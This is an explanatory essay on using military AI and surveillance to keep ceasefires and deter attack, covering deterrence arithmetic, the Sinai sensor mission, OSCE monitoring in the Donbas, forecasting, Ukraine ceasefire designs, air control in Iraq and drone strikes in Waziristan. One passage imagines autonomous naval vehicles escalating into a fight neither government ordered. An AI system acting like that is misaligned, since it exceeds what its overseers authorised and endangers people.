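# Using military AI to keep the peace and deter attack: methods, evidence and risks

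## How force and surveillance are supposed to prevent violence

Military artificial intelligence is software that does some of the observing, predicting or deciding that people in armed forces used to do. The term is loose. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) defines AI as the capacity of machines to imitate aspects of intelligent human behaviour, which covers both a program that picks out trucks in drone footage and one that aims a ship's gun at an incoming missile. Most of the debate about such systems concerns their use in combat, but governments also buy them to prevent fighting from starting or resuming: to watch a ceasefire line, guard a border, persuade a neighbour that an invasion would fail, or ensure that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation. The reasoning behind these purchases is older than the software, and much of it dates from the Cold War.

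### Keeping peace, imposing it and suppressing revolt

Peacekeeping means deploying observers or troops, normally with the parties' consent, to help a ceasefire or peace agreement hold. Traditionally, soldiers patrol a buffer zone between two armies and report what they see. The mission between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 2000 to 2008 was one of the few new missions of this type, as Dorn notes in *Peace Operations* (2018); most missions this century have also had to disarm fighters or protect civilians. The United Nations requires its peacekeepers to be impartial and to use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate. It also requires the consent of the main parties, because a mission without it risks becoming a party to the war.

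Peace enforcement is the use of force to impose or restore peace without needing all parties' consent. Under UN Peacekeeping's *Terminology*, it requires the Security Council's explicit authorisation. The 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait with the Council's approval, fits that definition. Dorn would call the war simply enforcement of international law, and would reserve "peace enforcement" for coercion against a party that keeps breaking a peace agreement after repeated warnings. Peace enforcement also overlaps with peacekeeping, since UN peacekeepers may use force to protect civilians where the state cannot.

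Pacification is the suppression of armed resistance in a territory so that a government or occupier can rule it. The word is most familiar from the Vietnam War, but according to Prados, in *The Conundrum of Pacification*, the Americans never agreed on its meaning, and the Pentagon's 1974 dictionary of military terms had no entry for it. It included moving peasants away from the guerrillas and into guarded settlements where security forces could watch them. South Vietnam set up roughly 12,000 of these "strategic hamlets" from 1962. Many were just a few houses behind a bamboo barrier, with no radio to call for help, and by the summer of 1963 the programme had stalled.

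Prados also recounts an exchange from late 1954, when a CIA officer in a provincial capital asked the deputy defence minister how far the government's control extended. The minister said it extended that far while the officials were there, but "when we go back to Saigon it goes back with us." Cameras appeal to a government in this position largely because they can stay after the officials leave, though watching a village falls well short of governing it.

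### Threats that stop and threats that move

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt, unlike brute force, works best as a threat that isn't carried out. Both deterrence and compellence (pressuring an opponent to act) rely on such threats.

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more from it than it would gain. For example, a defender can lay a minefield across an invasion route and wait, and the mines explode only if the invader chooses to advance. Compellence means using threats to make another side do something or give something up. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives an example from June 1945, when French troops occupying a province of northern Italy threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies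 until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and it withdrew.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent demand needs a deadline and must make clear how much compliance is enough. Unlike "stop where you are", for example, "go back" leaves open how far. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) add in *Delegating Destruction* that a government that gives in to a compellent threat does so publicly, which is embarrassing and may weaken it in the next dispute. According to Schelling, getting someone to stop what he is already doing involves much of the same difficulty. It is therefore harder for a peacekeeping force to make a militia end its nightly shelling than to deter it from starting.

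Either kind of threat needs an assurance that it won't be carried out if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stand still only if he believes that he won't be shot when he does.

### Quiet and peace

George (2000), in *Democracy and Peace*, sorts relations between states by how far they depend on threats. In a *precarious peace*, such as that between India and Pakistan over many years, it often takes military alerts, troop movements and explicit warnings to prevent war. In a *conditional peace*, deterrence stays in the background except in rare crises. George's example is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a *stable peace*, neither government considers force, even in a serious quarrel. When Eisenhower wanted British troops out of Suez in 1956, he threatened economic sanctions rather than force. A long absence of war doesn't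 show which kind of peace two countries have, so George suggests looking at whether their armies still draw up serious plans to fight each other.

Two states can avoid fighting without being at peace. The United States and North Korea, for example, have had no sustained military engagement since 1953, yet Diehl (2016), in *Thinking about Peace*, rightly does not call their relations peaceful.

The same distinction applies inside states. Lewis, Heathershaw and Megoran (*Illiberal peace?*, 2018) discuss Chechnya and Sri Lanka, where governments ended long wars by military victory and then kept order by coercion and by controlling information and territory, without genuinely negotiating over what had caused the fighting. They cite the term "fearful peace" for an absence of large-scale violence that rests on repression. They acknowledge that some citizens may still prefer it to civil war, and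 a signed agreement doesn't guarantee anything better, since Diehl reports that more than 40 percent of civil war settlements break down. But a fearful peace lasts only as long as the fear does, so the state has to keep paying for the soldiers, informers and cameras that produce it. Diehl adds that the way a force stopped the bloodshed can undermine later elections or human rights work, because the groups it suppressed are still there. Elections and courts also do badly without stability, however, and he does not claim to solve this problem.

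### The attacker's sum

A small piece of arithmetic captures most of what deterrence is meant to do. Let *s* be the chance that an attack succeeds and *B* the gain if it does. Let *r* be the chance that the victim or an ally retaliates, and *C* the cost of that retaliation to the attacker. The attack pays when

*s* × *B* > *r* × *C*

Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, which lowers *s*. Deterrence by punishment threatens damaging retaliation, which raises *r* or *C*. A threat's credibility is how likely its target thinks it is to be carried out, so the credibility of a threat to retaliate is the attacker's estimate of *r*. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, makes a similar distinction: denial disrupts the aggressor's forces and so changes the odds of success, while punishment damages civilian values and so increases the harm the aggressor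 suffers.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and retaliation would cost 300.

| Case | *s* | *B* | *r* | *C* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does the attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 300 | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| Denial | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2 | 300 | 50 | 60 | No |
| Likelier retaliation | 0.8 | 100 | 0.3 | 300 | 80 | 90 | No |
| Harsher retaliation | 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 450 | 80 | 90 | No |
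| Smaller prize | 0.8 | 70 | 0.2 | 300 | 56 | 60 | No |

Because the attacker's loss from retaliation is three times the value of the prize, raising *r* by 0.1 helps the defender as much as cutting *s* by 0.3. This makes punishment seem an efficient way to deter, but a small drop in the attacker's estimate of *r* can undo it. If that estimate falls from 0.3 to 0.26, the expected loss falls to 78 and the attacker again expects to gain from attacking.

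Likelier retaliation and harsher retaliation are probably not interchangeable in practice, though they are in theory. Tyler (2024) reports in *Perceptual Deterrence* that the perceived certainty of punishment affects people's behaviour more than any other feature of it, and that deterrence tends to be a costly way to get small gains in compliance. He studies individuals who break rules, so his findings apply more directly to a government watching its own population than to one facing a foreign army. A very large *C* can also lower *r*, because the target has reason to disbelieve a threat that would ruin the side carrying it out.

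Only the method in the last row reduces what an attacker would gain by winning. A settlement does this by giving him part of what he wants or by making trade worth more than conquest. Threats leave that gain unchanged, which is why quiet kept by fear differs from a settled peace.

### What the sum leaves out

The most obvious gap is misperception, because the attacker can only guess at all four quantities. If the true chance of retaliation is 0.3 and he believes it is 0.2, he attacks when the true figure would have deterred him. Schelling thought something similar happened in 1962, when the Soviet Union put weapons in Cuba despite an American warning, some part of which was unclear or hard to believe. An attacker can also probe by sending a patrol a little way over the line, calling it an accident if he meets resistance and going further next time if he does not. Schelling called this "salami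 tactics", and it works against a defender who has threatened to retaliate only against a large attack.

The inequality also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by waiting. The attacker in the denial row expects to gain 50 and lose 60, a net loss of 10. Suppose he also believes there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is about to strike first and do damage of 300. His expected loss from waiting is then 30, so if attacking would remove that danger, he should attack, even though the defences are unchanged. As Schelling put it, an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what one hoped to deter, and to do it sooner. Forces bought for deterrence can therefore bring on a war if they look too much like preparation for a first strike.

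Domestic politics can give a ruler a different benefit (*B*) and cost (*C*) from those of the country as a whole. A ruler might lose office by backing down, or gain glory from a war that conscripts fight and taxpayers pay for. A threat to harm the country may therefore not threaten the ruler's own interests.

### Where machines could change the numbers

Better detection affects both probabilities. An army that sees tanks massing can move its reserves in time, which lowers *s*, and a government that can prove who crossed the line can punish the attacker more easily, which raises *r*. But detection deters only if the attacker at least suspects that someone is watching, and if someone acts on what the sensors pick up. If every small violation is recorded but nobody responds, the violator learns that *r* is close to zero.

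Speed mainly helps denial, because a quick land grab depends on a slow defender and automatic defences can engage within seconds. But people need time to notice a fault in these systems. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city would not. Erskine and Miller imagine a military version in which autonomous vehicles from two navies meet under water and their reactions to each other escalate into a fight that neither government ordered.

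Large numbers of cheap machines could make an invasion too difficult to try, but they could also make one easier, since the attacker can buy them too. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects military AI to affect the balance between offence and defence and warns that it could also spread quickly and strengthen armed groups outside state control. Evidence is needed to determine which side gains more, and the answer may well differ between a sea crossing and a land border.

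Using machines in place of soldiers can also weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it. The attacker's calculation leaves out his own losses in the assault, and those losses are easier to bear when they are machines rather than soldiers. A defender can retaliate while risking fewer soldiers, which perhaps makes the threat of retaliation more believable. But a government that stations its own troops in the path of an attack shows the enemy something about how much it cares, and it shows less by stationing robots there.

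A defender can also commit itself in advance by automating its response, so that no one can back down. In survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public, Schwartz and Horowitz found some evidence, though not entirely consistent, that automation makes nuclear threats more credible or effective. They still regard such automation as extremely dangerous.

### Who, or what, decides to fire

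A *surveillance tool* collects and sorts information, such as a camera drone, a line of ground sensors, or a program that flags new trenches in satellite pictures. It does not use force or recommend it. A *decision-support system* analyses information or recommends actions to a person who decides. Erskine and Miller mention that contractors have tested such systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have argued for years over the legal wording, but radar-guided guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship have worked this way for decades.

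The same software can serve in all of these roles. A program that recognises tanks is a surveillance tool if it marks them on a map, part of a decision-support system if it ranks them as targets for an officer to strike, and part of an autonomous weapon if its output launches a missile.

The human role in using a weapon is usually described by its place in the "loop" from detecting a target to firing on it. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each use of force. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it, so unlike in the first arrangement, the weapon still fires if the operator is asleep, confused or cut off. Some writers add a human *out of the loop*, where nobody supervises the weapon after launch. None of these labels indicates how much thought a person gives each decision. An officer who approves a recommended target every few seconds is in the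 loop, but may still be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

One argument for delegating more of this work to machines is speed, because no human crew can deal one by one with a salvo that arrives in seconds. Machines can also keep watch through months when nothing happens, spare soldiers who might otherwise die on patrol, and apply the same rule every time, without anger or panic. One objection is that this consistency makes a faulty rule produce the same error everywhere at once. Even a sound rule leaves no room for judgement. Schelling remarked that no country is likely to go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, but a gun set to fire at whatever crosses will fire at them. If a machine kills the wrong people, the commander, the operator and the manufacturer can each blame one of the others,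 and Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will treat the software itself as responsible. A government that can use force without risking its own soldiers also has one less reason to avoid using it.

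## Monitoring ceasefires and warning peacekeepers

A ceasefire leaves two armies facing each other, each afraid that the other will use the pause to prepare an attack. Outside monitors can ease that fear by telling both sides what is happening. About a third of the 2,107 ceasefires reached between 1989 and 2018 provided for monitoring, according to Verjee's *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (2025). Drones, cameras and software have since made violations much easier to observe, but detecting them doesn't necessarily stop them.

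### From a sensor to a consequence

When a mortar crew fires across a ceasefire line at night, its side will face consequences only if six conditions hold. A sensor must be in range, and its signal must stand out from the background noise (detection). An analyst or a program must recognise the signal as mortar fire rather than thunder or quarrying (classification) and work out which side fired (attribution). The finding must reach people who can act on it, and they must respond in a way that the crew's commanders will mind.

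Because every step has to succeed, the chances multiply. Say the monitors detect 80 percent of violations, classify 90 percent of those correctly, attribute 20 percent of the remainder to one side, and get a response to 10 percent of what they attribute. Then

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0144

and a commander can expect trouble over about one violation in 70. Perfect detection would raise that only to one in 56. A response to half of the attributed violations would raise it to one in 14. These numbers are invented, but the point holds for any mission with good sensors and a weak response. In the attacker's sum, the product is *r*, the chance of retaliation, for a small violation.

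Artificial intelligence helps mainly with the early steps. A program can monitor hundreds of camera feeds through months when little happens, and with enough labelled examples it can learn to tell a howitzer from a tractor. It can also help identify who fired. If microphones at three or more known points record the same bang, the differences in arrival time show roughly where the sound came from, and software can repeat that calculation for thousands of bangs a night. The location largely settles who fired if it is deep in one side's territory, but not if it is in a disputed strip between the lines. Software can also merge reports from drones, cameras and patrols and draft a summary, but governments may not act on it.

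### The passes in the Sinai

After the 1973 war, Israel held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for armoured forces across Egypt's Sinai desert. Egypt wanted them back. Israel, which the war had caught by surprise, feared losing its warning time. Its defence minister, Shimon Peres, said the country needed twelve hours' warning and would have only six under the proposed withdrawal. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) describes the compromise of September 1975. Israel gave up the passes, UN troops patrolled a buffer zone, and American civilians watched the passes with sensors. Israel kept a listening station nearby, and Egypt got its own.

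The Sinai Field Mission began work in February 1976 with between 200 and 300 sensors, many of them types that American forces had used in Vietnam. Most were seismic and could detect a vehicle up to 500 metres away and a person up to 50. Technicians laid them in strings of three at right angles to the road, so that a heavy vehicle also set off the more distant sensors, which gave some idea of its weight. A few had microphones that switched on for 15 seconds after three tremors in quick succession. Infrared beams across some roads showed a vehicle's direction by the order in which it broke them.

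Two operators in each watch station identified intruders by reading the sensor signals off paper charts and looking for the cause with binoculars, a telescope and a night scope. The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic, but also because of helicopters, gazelles, camels and rodents that gnawed the connectors. Over nearly four years, that comes to about 287,000 activations. The mission reported 90 violations in that time, or one for every 3,200 activations, and a few of those were by aircraft that the ground sensors may not have detected. An automatic classifier that wrongly flagged just 1 percent of the harmless activations would have raised nearly 2,900 false alarms, over thirty for each real violation. Modern software would have saved the operators much of the chart reading, but someone would still have had to check visually what had set off the sensors.

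When the operators found a violation, a State Department officer sent the same unencrypted message to Israel, Egypt and the UN, sometimes within five minutes. A joint commission of the parties, chaired by a UN official, met every month to deal with the reports. It attributed 67 of the 90 violations to Israel and 2 to Egypt, and the rest involved unidentified aircraft or people. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because the eastern sensor fields lay right beside the Israeli zone while the western ones were well away from the Egyptian zone. All the violations were minor, and the commission settled them easily.

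Assessments differ on how much the sensors mattered. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded in 1977 that the surveillance was less important than the presence of Americans. The UN force's Finnish commander, Ensio Siilasvuo, thought that the mission added very little security and that its equipment was old-fashioned. Vannoni disagrees and calls the monitoring a major contributor to the 1979 peace treaty, though he wrote for a centre at Sandia National Laboratories that exists to promote this sort of monitoring. His better evidence is two small incidents, one in which Israeli soldiers held rifle practice and another in which Egyptian builders set off explosives. Each time, the other side feared that the war had started again, and the mission found out what the noise was and told them. Such misperceptions can turn a stable ceasefire into a war, and the mission corrected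 these without punishing anyone.

He also has a good answer to the complaint about old equipment. Both armies could understand the sensors and had no reason to suspect they were being used to spy, as they might well have with more advanced equipment.

The mission shut down the sensors in the passes in January 1980, after spending a total of $92.7 million. It stayed until April 1982 to inspect both sides' forces as Israel left the rest of the peninsula, and cited only 29 minor violations in that time.

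### Counting shots in the Donbas

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include both Russia and Ukraine, sent civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. When fighting broke out in the eastern Donbas region, they also began monitoring the ceasefires that the parties agreed in Minsk in September 2014 and February 2015. Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka point out that the Minsk texts explicitly allowed technical monitoring. The mission used more of it than any mission before, with camera drones, fixed cameras, satellite pictures and acoustic sensors. According to Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, the drones let monitors observe at night and in places that were unsafe to enter or where the parties restricted their movement.

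The mission recorded over 1.5 million ceasefire violations between 2016 and 2021.

| Year | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| 2017 | about 400,000 |
| 2018 | about 312,000 |
| 2019 | 299,633 |
| 2020 | 134,767 |
| 2021 | almost 94,000 |

The Kyiv Post published the OSCE totals for 2019 and 2020, and the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV reported the 2021 total. The first two rows are calculated from OSCE's *2019 Trends and observations*, which puts the 2019 total 4 percent below that of 2018 and 25 percent below that of 2017.

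A "violation" here was usually a single explosion or burst of fire. OstroV's *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas* (2021) breaks down the 48,749 recorded in the year after a new truce in July 2020: 13,975 explosions, 9,316 projectiles in flight, at least 25,005 bursts of fire, and a few hundred muzzle flashes and flares. One shell might therefore be counted twice, in flight and on landing. The totals are a fair guide to whether the shooting was increasing or decreasing, but they can't be compared directly with the Sinai's 90 violations, each of which was an incident that a commission could discuss.

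They also leave out who fired, which Verjee and Sticher call the mission's fundamental weakness. The mission needed the approval of the states concerned, including Russia, to survive, so it avoided assigning direct responsibility even where readers could infer it. Western governments then mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies condemned Ukraine. Neither side heard much criticism from its own friends, which might have carried more weight. The OSCE (2021) stated in a fact sheet that the mission reported facts and did not investigate, and that it was up to the sides to stop the fighting.

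The trouble began earlier, in the Minsk agreements. Friedrich and Mackiewicz (2025), in *Presence without Power*, interviewed former mission staff and officials and found that the texts did not define the line of contact or what counted as a violation, and they included no mechanism for sanctions. Russia denied being a party to the conflict, and by 2017 its officers had left the joint centre where they were meant to handle incidents with Ukrainian officers. One interviewee said that Russia would often step up military activity just before a round of talks. If so, monitoring did not deter Russia, because the shooting was partly meant as a message to the people reading the reports.

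Popular Science's *The past and future of the drones that monitored ceasefires in Ukraine* recounts that the monitors logged hundreds more ceasefire violations on 23 February 2022. Russia invaded the next day, and the foreign staff left.

### Why one ceasefire held

The Donbas mission had better equipment than the Sinai mission but a worse result. The parties' aims probably explain most of the difference. Geography explains some of it, because the Sinai passes lay in a nearly empty desert inside a wide buffer zone, while the Donbas line ran for 420 kilometres through towns and villages. An effective joint commission also helped in the Sinai.

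By 1975 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had fallen out with his Soviet arms suppliers and hoped to recover the Sinai with American help. Another war would have wrecked that plan. Israel got warning time, an assured oil supply and a closer military relationship with Washington. Both governments had asked for the monitors, and both would lose something if the monitors left. Vannoni writes that states generally keep to arms control agreements when doing so serves their own political interests. In the Donbas, each side had consented to the observers without wanting the settlement they were there to protect. Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that Russia wanted control over Ukraine's domestic affairs and could use a half-working ceasefire to get it. Kyiv thought the political terms of the Minsk deal infringed its sovereignty and found them hard, perhaps impossible, to carry out.

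The July 2020 truce offers a rough test, within a single mission, of how much surveillance reduces ceasefire violations. The monitors had drones and cameras throughout. Recorded violations fell from 623 a day to 33 when the sides agreed on additional measures to strengthen the ceasefire, then rose to an average of about 257 a day in 2021. The two sides' decisions seem to have affected the number of violations far more than surveillance did.

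Verjee and Sticher think that ambiguity about who broke a ceasefire gives both sides a reason to cheat, and naming the violators might well have discouraged some of the routine shooting. It's hard to believe that it would have stopped the invasion, which Russia carried out openly and despite consequences far worse than criticism in an OSCE report.

### Does watching provoke violence?

Verjee, who advised on the peace process in South Sudan before he became a researcher, goes further and argues that monitoring can cause some of the violence it is meant to prevent. He describes four ways remote sensing did this in Ukraine before 2022. It gave fighters new targets, such as cameras, that they could attack in violation of the ceasefire without killing anyone. It tempted them to test what the monitors could detect. It made traditional patrols seem less valuable. And it may have improved the parties'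 military skills, since soldiers who learn to hide from a mission's drone, or to jam it, can presumably do the same to an enemy's.

The OSCE's own numbers show signs of the first two, and include 2,386 cases of signal interference in 2021. Attackers have a similar reason to strike the sensor barriers along a guarded border first.

PeaceRep's *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) reports that monitored ceasefires last significantly longer than others. Verjee accepts this correlation but says it does not show what monitors do from day to day or how fighters react. It is also weaker evidence that monitoring works than it seems, because governments that mean to keep a ceasefire may be more willing to accept observers. Their intentions would then explain both the monitoring and the peace. The correlation also covers monitoring of every kind, most of it without drones. Verjee and his co-author Valerie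 Sticher found that remote sensing increased compliance in Ukraine only minimally.

The attacks on equipment may show that the monitoring was effective. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that combatants shot at the mission's cameras and drones to blind the international community. They would have had little reason to do so if being observed didn't hurt them. Operators in the Sinai recalled that both armies tested the sensors to check how well they worked and whether the Americans were impartial. The tests did no harm and may even have built trust, so probing by itself isn't a sign that monitoring has backfired.

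Verjee's interviews with former monitors make a good case that all four things happened, but they can't show how much violence resulted. Shooting fell sharply after July 2020 while the drones were still flying, which suggests that this violence was a small part of the total. In practice, a mission should expect attacks on its sensors and agree beforehand on the consequences.

### Warning peacekeepers

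UN missions have used sensors for some time, mostly to protect their own people and to extend what patrols can see. Grand-Clément (2022) reports that motion-sensing cameras monitor parts of the buffer zone in Cyprus, and that the mission in Mali used radars, tethered balloons and drones. The Mali mission also monitored radio broadcasts for hate speech. Even with this equipment, missions still need the host government's consent. Mali's military rulers told the mission to leave in June 2023, and it had left by the end of the year.

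The UN's longest experience with drones is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where its mission, MONUSCO, began flying unarmed surveillance drones from the eastern city of Goma in December 2013. Staff in UN missions also log incidents in a shared database and plot them on maps, so commanders can see where attacks cluster and send patrols there. This is useful against a militia that raids villages and runs from soldiers. It was much less useful against M23, a rebel movement backed by Rwanda's army. M23 had been taking towns in the region since 2022 and captured Goma itself in January 2025. Its advance was obvious without drones, but the peacekeepers and the Congolese army were not strong enough to stop it.

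Jamming and false GPS signals interfere with navigation in eastern Congo, affecting both drones and crewed aircraft. Armed drones are now used in the war too, and villagers who hear an engine overhead cannot easily tell whether it belongs to the UN. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would withdraw about a quarter of the peacekeepers in nine missions because member states had not paid enough. Drones and software cost less than battalions, but using them to make up for these cuts would produce more warnings while leaving fewer soldiers to respond.

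Forecasting is meant to warn of violence before there is anything for a sensor to detect. Programs such as ViEWS, which researchers in Uppsala and Oslo developed, use data on past conflicts to publish monthly estimates of how many people will die in fighting, up to three years ahead. Much of their apparent skill can come from the fact that places with violence this month tend to have violence next month. Peacekeepers mostly know about those places already and want warnings about quiet districts where violence is about to break out.

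Outbreaks of that kind are rare, which makes a program's overall accuracy nearly useless as a measure. If 10 of 1,000 quiet districts will see an outbreak next month, a program that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other districts will issue about 58 warnings, 50 of them false. It will be right for about 95 percent of districts, while a program that always predicted peace would be right for 99 percent without issuing a single warning. More useful measures are the share of outbreaks that the program catches and the share of its warnings that come true. A warning that is right one time in seven may be enough to justify a phone call to a local chief or an extra patrol, but it is a weak basis for sending a battalion and an even weaker one for arresting people.

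### Designs for a line in Ukraine

Monitoring a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine would be the largest such job anyone has seriously planned. In *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War*, Charap, Haberman and colleagues (2025) measure a line of 3,300 kilometres, including coasts and international borders as well as the front. At the density of past missions, about 100 peacekeepers per kilometre, this line would require 330,000 peacekeepers, more than the UN has worldwide. Kemp counts only the front, which is just over 1,000 kilometres long, with a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide. At the same density, this would still require 100,000 people, and the zone would cover roughly 24 times the area that the Americans monitored in the Sinai.

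Hence the interest in machines. Charap and colleagues, who work at the research organisation RAND, match the equipment to the ground:

- tethered balloons with cameras, and satellites, over the forests near Belarus, where the main worry is troops massing for an invasion;
- long-range drones over the open steppe in the east, with radars on balloons that can trace a shell back to the gun;
- fixed cameras and microphones in towns, where people may not want yet more drones overhead;
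- camera buoys and uncrewed boats on the Dnipro river and the Black Sea.

All of this would feed a single centre, where AI would reduce the number of people needed to interpret the data. The purpose is to give "the referee" independent information, because neither Russia nor Ukraine believes the other. The monitors would tell the two countries little they couldn't find out themselves, since both will have plenty of their own sensors, as Charap and colleagues acknowledge.

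Kemp also suggests cheaper measures, such as boundary markers with built-in lights and cameras, and alarms around the depots where each side stores its withdrawn weapons. In *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, a brief for the European Leadership Network, Egeland and Dando (2025) propose adding instruments that pick up vibrations in the ground and air, which scientists already use to detect nuclear tests. They say these could supply time-stamped records of explosions, and that fibre-optic cables could even detect footsteps. Kemp notes that these sensors would help with attribution if monitors combined them with short-range microphones, but that someone would have to dig a trench for the cable, possibly close to the front line and in mined ground.

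These designs try to fix what went wrong after Minsk. Charap and colleagues want a precise ceasefire line, a demilitarised zone, a joint commission, and a rule that interfering with a sensor is itself a violation. Kemp wants both sides to have equal access to the data, much as the two sides there did in the Sinai, and agreed procedures for flying drones over the buffer zone. After years of drone warfare, neither soldiers nor civilians are likely to assume that an unfamiliar drone is harmless. Kemp also insists on keeping human monitors, because they can talk to frightened residents and negotiate with local commanders.

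Responding to violations remains the weak step. Without a way to follow up on them, Kemp writes, technology "just provides real-time reporting of bad behaviour". Friedrich and Mackiewicz would back the monitors with either a strong military force or economic sanctions that return automatically once Russian violations pass an agreed threshold. Moscow would find automatic sanctions easier to believe in because governments would not have to argue about them after every incident. But the monitors would need to be able to say who fired, which Russia prevented last time because it had a vote. And if the threshold were published, an army would know exactly how much it could shoot without triggering sanctions.

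## Policing from the air and plans for an international force

In the 1920s, Britain used aircraft to police Iraq, a method it called air control. Unlike the monitors in the Donbas, who could record violations but not punish them, the British could bomb a village within hours of an offence. But the pilots often could not tell who had committed it, and sometimes did not know which village they were over. Air control is probably the best-known attempt to pacify a country with better technology and few soldiers, and air force officers have held it up as a model ever since.

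### Air control in Iraq

Britain captured Iraq from the Ottoman Empire during the First World War and promised its people self-government, but stayed. In 1920 much of the country rebelled. Britain had 60,200 troops there and had to send 19 more battalions, according to Corum's *Air Control*. The campaign cost £40 million, left 1,040 soldiers on the British side dead or missing, and killed an estimated 8,450 rebels. The Royal Air Force (RAF) was two years old, and the army and navy wanted to break it up. The RAF offered to hold Iraq for far less money, and took command there in October 1922 with eight squadrons of aircraft and four companies of armoured cars. Military spending in Iraq fell from over £20 million to under £3.5 million in 1925, according to MERIP's book review *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992).

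The British began an operation with an ultimatum telling a tribe to return stolen camels, release hostages or pay its taxes. If the tribe refused, aircraft were supposed to drop warning notices. A minister told Parliament in 1937 that villagers in Waziristan, on India's north-west frontier, always had at least two days to leave, with a final notice about 24 hours before the bombing (Hansard, 1937). The aircraft then attacked houses, crops and livestock until the headmen submitted, and flew home without leaving a garrison. BBC's *The 1920s British air bombing campaign in Iraq* reports that in November 1923 chiefs in a district on the Euphrates ignored a summons. The RAF bombed for two days, and many of the headmen surrendered.

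This was compellence by punishment, and it avoided a common weakness of compellence, because the tribe knew exactly what would end the bombing. The RAF hoped that a few harsh raids would make later ones unnecessary. In 1921 one of its officers advised it to pick the most inaccessible village of the most prominent tribe and attack it day and night, so that next time a threat would be enough. Threats alone sometimes worked. In 1933 Yemeni raiders who had taken livestock and hostages from a tribe under British protection near Aden gave everything back, including the ransom money, when the British threatened to bomb them.

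Corum accepts that air control worked against cattle thieves and small raiding parties, though often only for a year or so. But air power alone did not put down any of the serious rebellions in Iraq. The RAF bombed Sulaimaniya, the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud, for several months without noticeably affecting his supporters' morale or their demand for self-government. Combined air and ground operations took three years to drive him into exile, and he came back in 1930. This time the British prohibited bombing villages because they expected it to win him support.

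London could announce that it had withdrawn the British army, but Indian brigades had replaced it. The government of India paid for them, so some of the saving was a cost shifted to India. In October 1924, Turkish forces withdrew from the border near Mosul after the RAF had moved squadrons forward and bombed them a few times. Admirers of air control often cite this withdrawal, but Corum points out that six infantry battalions had also moved up.

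The bombing also depended on the RAF's Special Service officers, who lived among the tribes, chose the villages to hit and judged when a tribe had had enough (Satia, 2014, *Drones*). Some mapped villages for bombing while staying there as guests, and told their hosts what they were doing. Even with this help, pilots lost their way, failed to see whole tribes on the move and quite often bombed the wrong town. When they found the right one, they often missed it. Over the north-west frontier in November 1928, 102 of 182 bombs fell outside the target villages. These errors killed people and also weakened the threat, because a tribe that may be bombed however it behaves has less reason to behave. Even an accurate raid punished a whole village for what a few bandits had done.

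No one knows how many civilians died. Officials in Baghdad treated the effects of bombing as guesswork, and the RAF learned to report casualties vaguely. Satia writes that a hundred casualties in one operation were not unusual. Arthur Harris, who commanded a squadron in Iraq and later led the bombing of Germany, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a village in 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants. After protests in Parliament, the Air Ministry began to stress its warnings and claimed that raids mostly damaged property. Corum finds that aircraft often bombed frontier tribes in the 1920s without warning. He notes that the army's punitive expeditions had burned crops and shelled villages, so air control may have been no crueller than what it replaced.

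### Drones over Waziristan

Waziristan is now part of Pakistan, and in June 2004 the CIA began attacking militants there with drones. The Americans had already tried to find targets from the air without agents on the ground during the Vietnam War, using the sensor barrier in Laos. Drones can do this much better because they can circle over one house for a day. The RAF had bombed villages to make them obey, whereas the CIA wanted to kill particular people, mainly from al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the allied Haqqani network. It knew some by name, but in "signature strikes" it attacked unidentified people because they behaved like militants. Software now helps with such judgements, as in Gaza and Iran.

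Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, use a database from the research organisation New America that lists 414 strikes, which killed between 2,366 and 3,702 people, including 245 to 303 civilians. The civilian figure is uncertain because the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, Pakistani newspapers often printed high civilian tolls without evidence, and militants sometimes sealed off the site.

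It is hard to tell whether the strikes reduced militant violence, because the CIA did not choose their dates at random. If it struck when it expected an attack, violence would tend to follow strikes even if they prevented some of it. If it struck when militants were moving house and disorganised, violence would fall for reasons unrelated to the strikes.

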